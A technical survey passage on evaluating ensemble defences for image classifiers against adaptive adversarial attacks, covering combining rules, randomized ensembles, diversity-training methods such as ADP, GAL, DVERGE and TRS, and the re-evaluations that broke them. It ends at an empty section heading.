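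Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace this work, because someone can build a fragile defence that stops any given attack. AutoAttack had been run on four of the defences they attacked, and on two it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks succeeded completely. A 2022 study by Croce and colleagues supports their argument. It covered nine defences that adjust the image or the network during classification, and the most effective attack differed from case to case. All nine published robustness figures were too high, and four of the defences made an already robust network slightly less robust.

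## Attacking an ensemble of classifiers as one model

An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same image and combines their outputs into one answer. Defenders hope that a perturbation that fools one member will not fool the rest. If three members each err on 20% of the adversarial images built using another network, and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 10.4% of them.

That calculation assumes the attacker built the images without looking at the members. A white-box attacker knows every member and the rule that combines them, and can search for one perturbation that fools enough of them at once. Low transfer between members makes this search harder but does not guarantee that it will fail.

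### What to differentiate

The combining rule determines which loss the attacker should use.

| Rule | The ensemble's answer | What the attacker differentiates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities or logits | Class with the highest average | Loss of the averaged output, through every member |
| Majority vote | Label that most members choose | Loss of the average probabilities, as a smooth stand-in |
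| Error-correcting code | Class whose code is closest to the members' outputs | Logit loss on the combined class scores, without the saturating steps |
| Rejection on disagreement | The shared label, or no label | Sum of all members' losses towards one wrong class |
| Random choice | Label of one member, drawn afresh for each image | Each member's own loss in turn, checked against the expected accuracy |

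An ensemble that averages its members' outputs is a network with several branches, so PGD works on it unchanged. But if the ensemble averages probabilities, a very confident member adds almost nothing to the gradient because its softmax is saturated. The attacker can then compute the gradient from the members' logits and use the ensemble's real output to check whether the attack succeeded.

An ensemble's vote changes only when some member switches label, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can use the gradient of the members' average probability instead, but the average can disagree with the vote. For example, if two members give the true class 45% and a wrong class 55%, while the third gives the true class 99%, the average favours the true class by 63% to 37%, even though the vote is already wrong. An attacker should therefore apply the real vote at every step and keep any image that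 succeeds. Rules that take a median of the members' scores, such as CrossMax, should be checked in the same way.

If the ensemble rejects images on which its members disagree, an untargeted attack may trigger the rejection by making the members predict different wrong classes. The attacker avoids this by picking one wrong class and changing the image to make every member predict it.

### Three linear members

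A linear example shows how much an ensemble can gain. Suppose three copies of the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 inputs and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, each give the image a score of 0.5. Moving every input by ε in the worst direction for one member lowers its score by 3,072 × 0.01 × ε, so an ε of about 0.016, or 4/255, is enough to fool it.

Now average the three scores, and suppose that the signs of the members' weights are independent and random. For any input, all three signs agree a quarter of the time, and the averaged weight has size 0.01. Otherwise two signs cancel and leave a third of that. The average size is

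¼ × 0.01 + ¾ × 0.0033 = 0.005

The averaged score is half as steep, so the attacker needs twice the l-infinity budget, just over 8/255. The required budget grows slowly with more members. With twelve, the attacker would need about 4.4 times the budget for a single member.

Suppose instead that the members use separate inputs, 1,024 each, with weights of ±0.03 so that each is as steep as before. The averaged weights all have size 0.01, and the averaged score is as steep as any single member's. The ensemble is no harder to attack than one member, because an l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every input by the full ε and so attack all three members at once. The gradients are at right angles here and nearly at right angles with random signs, so the angle between gradients does not determine how much averaging helps. Under an l2 budget, the attacker would need a perturbation √3 (about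 1.7) times as large as for a single member in both cases.

If the ensemble decides by majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only two of the three members. In the random-sign case with equal scores, this makes no difference to the l-infinity attacker, because fooling two members takes twice the budget of fooling one, and so does overturning the average. But if the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 5, the attacker can ignore the third member and win the vote with just over 8/255. Overturning the average score of 2 would take about 33/255, because the third member's high confidence raises the average but gives it no extra votes.

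Adversarial examples often transfer between the members of a real ensemble, so the members share more weaknesses than they would if the signs were random. The doubling is therefore an optimistic estimate for three networks trained on the same task.

### Joining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They examined two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other, and a third they assembled from unrelated detectors. For each dataset they sampled 100 test images, left out those the classifier already got wrong, and ran an attack that, like Carlini and Wagner's, looks for the smallest successful l2 change.

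Feature squeezing compares the classifier's probabilities on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. For each pair of versions, the detector adds up the absolute differences in probability, and it rejects the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, and the filter removes large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy on a test set of half clean images and half adversarial images made by an attacker who did not know about the detector.

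Colour reduction is a staircase function, so it has no useful gradient. He and colleagues optimised over the original and smoothed versions together and ran the complete detector on the intermediate images to see which ones passed. They succeeded on every image, both against the complete detector and against each part in the settings below. These are the average l2 changes:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
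|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter alone (2 × 2) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Complete detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the complete detector took a change 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took a smaller change, which is odd because an image that passes the detector gets nearly the same wrong answer with and without colour reduction, so it should normally fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The attack on colour reduction alone must have missed smaller changes. It followed the gradient of the network without the reduction and relied on chance to find images that still fooled the classifier after colour reduction. All these distances are upper bounds on the smallest change needed, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest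 possible attack.

The second defence, "specialists+1", comes from Abbasi and Gagné. For each class, one specialist learns to tell apart the classes most often confused with it under FGSM attack, and another learns the remaining classes. Adding a generalist trained on every class makes 21 classifiers for MNIST. If the generalist and every specialist that covers its chosen class agree, the ensemble returns that class. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and it can reject the image if the winning class has too few votes.

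The attacker needs full agreement on a wrong class t. He and colleagues therefore minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

where J penalises a member for not answering t, and the sum runs over the members that know class t. With randomly chosen targets, the attack won unanimous agreement on every image. The average change was 2.50, or 81% more than for a single classifier. Part of that increase probably comes from the random targets, since the comparison attack could settle for any wrong class. For the 33 images whose target was a common confusion, the average was 1.86.

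For the third test, they joined three detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any one of them objected. One detector is a classifier trained on clean and adversarial images, another does the same with a network's internal signals, and the third estimates how typical an image's final-layer features are. With D(x) as the highest of the three detector scores, positive when at least one detector objects, they added an extra class to the classifier:

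G(x)_reject = (D(x) + 1) · (largest logit of the classifier)

The extra class has the highest score exactly when a detector flags the input, provided that the largest logit is positive. An ordinary attack on this enlarged classifier, aimed at a wrong class other than "reject", then evades the detectors and fools the original classifier at the same time. The average change to the image rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see.

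He and colleagues suggest that joining the detectors helped so little because images that fool one often fool another. Images built against either of the two trained detectors passed the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added very little. But only 43% to 51% of images transferred between the two trained detectors, and images built against the third passed the others about a fifth of the time. The joint loss succeeded despite this partial transfer.

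### Error-correcting codes and mixed precision

Verma and Swami tried to make the members of an ensemble behave differently by giving each one a different task. Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one bit of it. The ensemble returns the class with the nearest codeword. If "cat" is 000000 and "dog" is 111000, the attacker has to flip two bits to change the prediction from "cat" to "dog", because with one bit flipped, the output is still closer to "cat". On CIFAR-10, they reported 57% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

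The designers also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. They took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, although it ended far above the accuracy possible at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to the code, which passed each member's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, and then through a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. This sequence made the gradient numerically unstable.

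They removed the sigmoids and the logarithm that followed, and used Carlini and Wagner's logit loss on the combined scores. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, restarted five times and kept any adversarial example found along the way, which brought accuracy under 5%. Giving the members different tasks had not prevented them from sharing adversarial examples, and most of the apparent robustness came from the sigmoids and logarithm.

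EMPIR varies the numerical precision of its members instead. On CIFAR-10, it takes a majority vote of three networks. One uses full precision, another uses 4 bits for its weights and 2 for its activations, and the third uses 2 bits for both. The designers reported 13.5% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Their code already used a form of BPDA to get gradients through the rounding, but their evaluation lacked a good attack on all three members together. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three sets of probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original.

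### Members that see transformed images

Another approach trains each member on images altered by a different transformation. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) built ensembles of 72 such members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, using transformations such as rotation, shifting, blurring and compression. They compared several ways to combine the members' outputs: choosing a member at random, taking a majority vote, voting over each member's top two labels, and averaging probabilities or logits.

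Most of their tests used adversarial images built on an undefended network. Their white-box test on CIFAR-100 attacked the majority vote greedily. At each step, they chose a member that still classified the image correctly and added an FGSM perturbation against it, stopping when most members were wrong or the total change to the image exceeded a limit. They measured this change as its l2 norm divided by that of the image. With a limit of 0.05, only 7.4% of the images fooled the vote. With a limit of 0.275, 71.8% did, and they fooled 18 of the 22 members on average.

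Meng and colleagues argue that such attacks take a lot of computation and are easy to notice. The strongest took 34 seconds per image, which is practical for an evaluator. The second objection is better, because the change of 0.275 is well beyond the usual budget. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value would come to about 0.06 on their scale for an image of medium brightness. But adding up single-step perturbations wastes much of the budget, because one member's perturbation can undo another's. We can therefore infer little from the 7.4% about what a joint attack could do within a small budget.

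Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined the same kind of ensemble on MNIST. They separated the 14 transformations that can be undone exactly, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns, from the 58 that cannot. For a reversible transformation, an attacker can perturb the transformed image and then undo the transformation to get a perturbation of the original.

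PGD images built on one member of the reversible group fooled another member about 60% of the time on average. Attacking only the member whose images transferred best reduced the majority vote's accuracy from 99.70% to 16.74%. That attack changed the images by about 0.61 on the scale that Meng and colleagues used. A second attack combined the perturbations for all members not yet fooled, giving more weight to those whose images transferred best, and did as well with a limit of 0.3:

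| Combining rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random member | 99.36% | 17.41% |
| Majority vote | 99.70% | 16.65% |
| Vote over top two labels | 96.48% | 38.36% |
| Average probabilities | 99.68% | 16.97% |
| Average logits | 99.68% | 19.23% |

How the perturbations were combined mattered more than the rule the ensemble used. When Liao and colleagues kept only the largest perturbation at each pixel, the majority vote still scored 90.40%. They never differentiated the members' joint loss, although shifts, flips and quarter turns are all differentiable, so even the lower scores may overstate the ensemble's robustness.

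Ensembles of irreversible transformations kept around 50% accuracy under PGD, and accuracy hardly changed as the number of members grew from 14 to 56. Liao and colleagues conclude that the remaining robustness comes from the irreversible transformations, not the number of members. Their evidence about the number of members is stronger than their evidence about the transformations. They believed they could not map perturbations back through an irreversible transformation, so they attacked these ensembles only with adversarial images generated against an undefended network. But backpropagation does not need an inverse. A Gaussian blur is differentiable, and BPDA can often handle compression or colour reduction. The irreversible group faced a weaker attack, which may account for its higher accuracy.

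### Picking a member at random

A randomised ensemble draws one member for each image and returns that member's prediction. It takes no more computation to run than a single network, and the attacker cannot know which member will be drawn. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gave a theoretical argument for this defence.

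They describe defence as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks the perturbations. The attacker gains from errors but loses a small amount, λ, for each image altered. They prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack can be best responses to each other. They also prove that any fixed classifier does worse than some random mixture of itself and a second classifier, which is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. In a drawing with a few data points, attackers can fool the original classifier on eight points and an adversarially trained one on seven. Choosing between the original and a second classifier with equal probability makes six of the old attacks work only half the time, but adds three new attacks that also work half the time. The expected number of points fooled falls to 6.5.

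This proof assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty λ for each altered image, and the theorem requires the first classifier's probability to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. As λ approaches zero, that probability approaches 1 and the second classifier's probability approaches zero. A standard white-box attacker incurs no penalty for altering an image within the perturbation budget, so the theorem does not cover the usual robustness test.

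Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture. They adversarially trained one network, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack seemed suitably adaptive because it used the exact average of the two networks' losses, with no sampling error.

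The attack was weak because it followed the gradient of the members' average loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that for linear members, this gradient is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so PGD attacks an in-between classifier that the defence never uses. Suppose the defence picks one of two members at random with equal probability. The first errs if the first pixel falls by 0.45, the second errs if the second pixel falls by 0.45, and the l2 budget is 0.5. Spending the whole budget on one pixel fools one member, and therefore succeeds on half the draws. Following the average gradient lowers each pixel by only about 0.35, which fools neither member.

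Their attack, ARC, works on the members in turn:

1. Start with the member that the defence picks most often, and estimate the direction and distance to its nearest decision boundary.
2. Add a step in that direction to the current perturbation, large enough to fool the member if the boundary is within reach, and rescale the result to the permitted length.
3. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.
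4. Move on to the next member, and repeat the whole cycle from the new image.

For linear two-class members that all classify the image correctly, a one-pass version of ARC provably finds a perturbation that lowers expected accuracy whenever one exists. It need not find the worst one. Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixture with several network designs and compared it with its own first member:

| Network and test | First member alone, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the expected loss | Mixture, ARC |
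|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

A simple calculation also shows that the 61.1% accuracy measured with PGD on the expected loss overstates the ResNet-20 mixture's robustness. The mixture used its first member about 90% of the time, and an attacker who ignored the second member would leave the first with 45.7% accuracy. Even if the second member were then always right, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or 51.1%. Random restarts raised the measured accuracy slightly, to 63.0%, because they found images with a higher expected loss that fooled the members less often.

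Dbouk and Shanbhag also drew at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, which encourages members to have different weaknesses. Each member correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial images made against the others, but none of those made against itself. Fooling only one member would therefore leave an expected accuracy of about 58%. PGD on the expected loss left 43.4%, and ARC left 14.9%. A single perturbation could therefore fool several members at once, even though attacks on one member seldom transferred to the others.

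None of this rules out a useful random mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing between two members helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under the strongest possible attacks, and let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation. A random choice beats the better member only if

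q > |η₁ − η₂|

The best mixture then weights its two members equally and has an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. If each member errs on 50% of images under attack and q is 20%, the mixture errs on 40%. But its error rate is always at least half that of the weaker member.

The mixture from Pinot and colleagues fails this condition because its second member has almost no robustness. With the ResNet-20 figures, η₁ is about 54% and η₂ is 100%, so q would have to exceed 46%. On about 84% of the images where the attacker can fool the first member, there would have to be no single perturbation that fools both, which is very unlikely because perturbations transfer between members. The reported best setting, which chooses one member 90% of the time, was also a warning sign, since an uneven mixture of two members can never be the only best choice.

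Random selection is more likely to help when the two members are of similar strength. Dbouk and Shanbhag used their analysis to design BARRE, which trains members for random selection. They report robustness similar to that of adversarial training and of an ensemble that runs every member, with a fraction of the computation. The advantage they claim for random selection is therefore mainly that classification takes less computation, not the large gain in robustness that the first experiments seemed to show.

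## Training ensemble members to fail on different inputs

A joint attack beats an ensemble when one perturbation fools enough of its members. Several groups have tried to prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises similarity between members. ADP targets similarity in the scores of the wrong classes, GAL in the gradients, and DVERGE in the fragile features that members rely on. TRS also targets similarity in the gradients, but requires smoothness as well.

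### Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

Training networks from different random weights does little to make them fail on different inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, separately trained two ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, then attacked one with adversarial images generated using the other. Ten gradient steps within a perturbation budget of 0.03 cut the attacked ensemble's accuracy from 88.9% to 8.6%. On MNIST, the most effective transferred attack reduced accuracy to 85.7% with a budget of 0.1 and to 0.7% with a budget of 0.3.

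Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, explain this sharing with a conjecture by Ilyas and colleagues. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label well, but people do not notice them and a small perturbation can change them. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same ones. A perturbation that imitates the "truck" pattern for one network will therefore often imitate it for another.

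The usual measure of shared vulnerability is the transfer rate, the fraction of adversarial examples made on one network that also fool another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a different one. It is the number of different perturbations an attacker needs to fool a set share of the networks in a pool on a given image, divided by the number of networks in the pool. A network counts as fooled if at least one of the perturbations works on it. If the pool has 20 networks and the share is 85%, the attacker has to fool 17. If one perturbation fools all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05, and if it takes six, the score is 0.3.

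Finding the smallest set of perturbations that fools every network is NP-hard, so its size is estimated with a greedy search. The search attacks all the networks jointly, sets aside those it fooled, attacks the rest, and repeats. The estimate can be too high but never too low, and a weak attack raises it, which makes the pool look more diverse than it is.

They compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. The networks in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, those in the second also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third also differed in architecture. The pool with mixed architectures had the highest score, most clearly at a budget of 0.05. However, the score is set to its maximum of 1 when no set of perturbations reaches the required share, so at a small budget, networks that are individually hard to fool will look diverse. The mixed-architecture pool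 kept its lead at larger budgets, where this matters less.

In their other MNIST experiment, they trained 20 varied networks further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. The number of perturbations needed to cover 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual networks barely changed. A defender who trains ensemble members on one teacher's labels could lose diversity in the same way, and testing each member alone would not reveal the loss.

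An attacker submits only one image to an ensemble, so the number of members matters less than whether a single perturbation can fool most of them. The four training methods try to make such perturbations rare.

### ADP: disagreeing about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members to agree on the correct class but disagree about the others. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each member's probabilities for an image, drops the one for the true class, and scales the remaining list to length 1. These lists form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

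D = det(MᵀM)

D is the squared volume that the lists span. It is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if two of them coincide. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of their lists. Training minimises

Σ (cross-entropy of each member) − α · H − β · ln D

where H is the entropy of the members' average probabilities, which is higher when they are more spread out. Without the entropy term, training would push every wrong class towards zero and leave nothing to diversify.

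CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so three members can take three each. Given a picture of a dog, one member might put 70% on "dog" and 10% each on "car", "frog" and "ship", while the other two each divide their remaining 30% among a different three of the other six classes. Pang and colleagues expected that a perturbation that pushed one member towards "frog" would affect the others differently.

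The tests used an ensemble of three ResNet-20 members and ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, ADP raised accuracy under attack from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. Its clean accuracy was 93.4%. On MNIST, ADP raised accuracy under attack from 50.7% to 82.8% at a budget of 0.1.

The entropy term alone, without the diversity term, produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy at 0.02 to 26.8%. Pang and colleagues show that this term acts much like label smoothing, which can mask gradients. They also found that it made the members more diverse by itself, so diversity could also explain the gain.

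Tramèr and colleagues re-examined ADP in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks. They saw nothing in its loss that seemed likely to break the gradient, so they expected standard attacks to work, but two of the published results looked odd. ADP appeared to beat adversarial training, and PGD often did worse than the same attack started from the original image. The evidence that ADP beat adversarial training is mixed, because the figures they compared, 30.4% for ADP and 27.8% for adversarial training, come from different attacks. Against PGD, adversarial training did better than ADP, at 32.8%.

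The other oddity has a simple cause. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, which add up to ε, but the permitted range for each pixel is 2ε wide. If the random start puts a pixel at the wrong edge, ten steps bring it back only to its original value. Tramèr and colleagues took the released ensemble, for which the original paper reported 48.4% at 0.01, and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy |
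|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 (original) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added, 20 steps | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not improve the attack further. The Brendel-Bethge attack instead starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Here, the starting image was made by PGD with a budget of 0.15. No stage required a new loss or a substitute for the gradient. The ensemble had no measurable robustness even at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, but the original attack had stopped too soon to show this.

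### GAL: turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi diversified the gradients themselves. If two members' losses rise in the same direction, a step that harms one harms the other. They therefore measured the cosine similarity between the members' loss gradients, ∇Jₐ and ∇J_b, for every pair, and added this gradient alignment loss (GAL) to the average cross-entropy:

GAL = ln Σ exp( cos(∇Jₐ, ∇J_b) )

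The formula sums over all pairs of members and is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine among them. For two members, the ideal value is −1, which means opposite gradients. Five gradients cannot all be opposite to one another, and their largest cosine can be no lower than −0.25. Ordinary ReLU networks caused trouble because their gradients contain many zeros, so Kariyappa and Qureshi used leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through.

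GAL was designed to defend against adversarial images transferred from other models, and was tested only on those. For an ensemble of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, the strongest transferred attack tested at a perturbation budget of 0.03 left 50.0% accuracy with GAL, compared with 8.6% for the ordinary ensemble. At 0.09, the strongest attack left 11.7% with GAL. GAL also lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. Ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on a fixed outside network, did better than GAL alone, with 65.9% accuracy at the 0.03 budget, and combining the two gave 71.3%.

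Direct attacks gave a very different result. *TRS* (2021) reports that 50 steps of PGD reduced a GAL ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.3% at a perturbation size of 0.01 and to 0.6% at 0.02. GAL also did not do well at making members fail on different inputs. When Yang and colleagues trained three members with it, more than 80% of adversarial examples still transferred between two of them.

### DVERGE: separating the fragile features

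DVERGE works on the fragile patterns directly. Suppose one training image shows a truck and another a cat. For member j, the method searches for an image z within ε of the truck that produces nearly the same internal signals as the cat:

z = the image within ε of the truck that minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(cat)‖²

Here fⱼ is the output of one hidden layer, which the method picks at random for each pass through the data. A person still sees a truck in z, but member j responds as if it were a cat, so z contains the patterns that make j fragile. Every other member then trains to label z "truck". The members train in turn, and each update moves one member away from the weaknesses the others have at that point.

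This resembles adversarial training, except that no member trains on attacks against itself. Each member can keep its own fragile patterns, which help clean accuracy, as long as the other members do not depend on them too.

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, using 50 steps of PGD from five random starts at a budget of 0.03. With DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the images that fooled one member fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% with ADP. When they attacked whole ensembles of three, five and eight members with the same number of steps and starts, DVERGE was more robust than ADP and GAL at every size, though they call its white-box robustness "still quite low". *TRS* reports that 50 steps of PGD left a DVERGE ensemble with 37.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and 10.5% at 0.02.

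An ensemble can therefore have a transfer rate of a few per cent at 0.03 and still misclassify nearly nine in ten images under attack at 0.02. As with the ARC attack on DVERGE members, a perturbation built against all the members can succeed even when one built against a single member does not transfer to the others.

### TRS: why dissimilar gradients also need smoothness

*TRS* gives a theoretical reason why separating the gradients is not enough. It calls a network β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. For a perturbation δ of l2 length at most ε, the loss can then rise by no more than

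∇L · δ + βε²/2

If the attacker moves along one member's gradient and another member's gradient is at right angles to it, the first term is zero for the second member, so its loss can rise by at most βε²/2. The attack therefore barely affects that member when β is small, but a large β allows almost any rise in loss, because the member's gradient may turn as soon as the attacker leaves the original image.

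An example with two pixels shows how this happens. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels, each limited to 8/255, or about 0.031, and let two members have the losses

L₁ = a + b − 0.01 · sin(100a)

L₂ = a + b − 0.01 · sin(100b)

At the original image, the gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are at right angles. Yet an FGSM step against the first member, which raises b by the full budget, raises both losses by 0.031. Raising both pixels by the full budget increases each loss by 0.063, just as it would without the sine terms. The members have the same weakness, but the sine terms mask it by turning each gradient at the original image, the only point where training measured the angle. Once both pixels have been raised by the full budget, the first entry of the first member's gradient has grown from 0 to 2.

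Doubling the height of the ripples to 0.02 changes the gradients to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is −1, the best possible score for a pair under GAL. They also cancel, so the gradient of the average loss is zero and FGSM returns the original image. Raising both pixels still increases each loss by 0.063, so the diversity term has masked the gradient without protecting the ensemble. PGD would still work with a random start, because the gradient of the average loss points in the harmful direction almost everywhere else. With ripples of height 0.04, small gradient steps move a pixel to the harmful edge from only a third of the possible starting points and get stuck from the rest.

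The TRS method, short for transferability reduced smooth, therefore adds two penalties for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(∇L₁, ∇L₂)| + λ_b · max( ‖∇L₁‖ + ‖∇L₂‖ )

The absolute value pushes the members' gradients towards right angles, since opposite gradients would make the members' predictions conflict. The maximum is taken over all images within a small l-infinity distance of the training image, and is estimated with a few steps of PGD during training. Keeping the gradient small throughout this region, not only at the image itself, discourages abrupt changes in the loss.

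*TRS* tests versions of the method with parts removed. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with an ensemble trained by ordinary boosting for comparison:

| Training | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 50 steps, 0.01 | PGD, 50 steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (AdaBoost) | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, short gradients at the image only | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
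| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine penalty alone doubled accuracy under one-step FGSM, but accuracy fell to zero under PGD, even at half the perturbation budget. *TRS* attributes this to a lack of smoothness. The result is also consistent with the kind of gradient masking that one-step adversarial training can produce. The two explanations are compatible, since sharp curvature makes a single gradient misleading. Full TRS has lower accuracy than the cosine penalty under FGSM but much higher accuracy under PGD, so a comparison using FGSM alone would have favoured the weaker defence.

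On MNIST, under 50 steps of PGD, full TRS kept 93.0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 85.1% at 0.15, compared with 69.2% and 28.8% for DVERGE. Both budgets are smaller than the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

The theorem in *TRS* supports the method less strongly than its summary suggests. For a targeted attack built on one network, it bounds the probability that the attack also succeeds on another by

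(r₁ + r₂) / ( m − εB · (1 + √((1 + s)/2)) − βε² )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the networks' average losses on clean images, m is the smallest loss that either network gives the target label on a clean image, B is the greatest length of a gradient, and s is the highest cosine similarity between the gradients anywhere. The bound applies only while the denominator is positive. Lowering s from 1 (identical directions) to 0 (right angles) reduces the factor that multiplies εB from 2 to 1.71, or by about 15%, whereas halving B halves the whole term. The bound therefore depends mostly on the gradients being short and steady, which would make a single network more robust too. *TRS* likewise found in experiments that the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty. A ReLU network strictly has no finite β, because its gradient jumps at every kink, so the theorem motivates the training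 method but guarantees nothing about such networks.

### Transferred images and direct attacks

These methods have helped most against transferred images. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.06, nearly twice the usual one, *TRS* reports more than 25% accuracy under transferred attacks for its own method and less than 6% for every other ensemble tested. Yang and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 altered versions of it, which were made on three other ensembles with several attacks. Even on this strict test, DVERGE did better than ADP and GAL.

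This helps against attackers who can only build images on other networks. Attackers who can submit images and see the scores can do better, for example with a random search on the ensemble itself. A white-box attacker may be able to fool all the members at once even if they are smooth and their gradients are at right angles, as in the earlier linear example with separate inputs. Yang and colleagues say that DVERGE has to rely on adversarial training against white-box attacks. When they combined the two, clean accuracy and resistance to transferred images were higher than with adversarial training alone, but resistance to larger white-box perturbations was lower. They attribute this to the members' limited capacity, some of which goes to diverse fragile features instead of robust ones.

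Later figures for these methods can look much better than the re-evaluations. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 ensembles of eight ResNet-20 members that average their outputs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1% | 35.5% |
| GAL | 80.9% | 36.8% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 39.2% |
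| TRS | 83.2% | 9.1% |

The ADP row must describe a different kind of ensemble from the one Tramèr and colleagues attacked, whose accuracy fell to zero at a third of this budget. Adding five members is unlikely to account for the difference. The most plausible cause is adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy, and this ADP ensemble scored 82.1% on clean images while the original scored 93.4%. If so, the 35.5% is not evidence that the diversity term improves robustness. Crediting ADP would require a comparison with the same eight members adversarially trained without it.

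The GAL ensemble also depended heavily on how it combined its members' predictions. Deng and Mu tried a rule that scores each class by the highest probability any member gives it. Under this rule, accuracy was 32.0% against 20 steps of PGD and 9.3% against AutoAttack, so PGD alone would have overstated the ensemble's robustness by at least 22 points.

Deng and Mu also prove that combining two networks lowers the expected error on pairs of unaltered images that lie close together but belong to different classes, assuming the networks already do reasonably well on them. The proof gives no bound on the error an attacker can cause by searching for a perturbation against both networks.

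## A worked evaluation: the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

The diversity methods train several networks to fail on different inputs. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) instead looked for diversity inside a single network. In August 2024 they reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. An attack published that November seemed to defeat the defence, but it contained a serious bug. The corrected attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.3%.

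### Four resolutions and many layers

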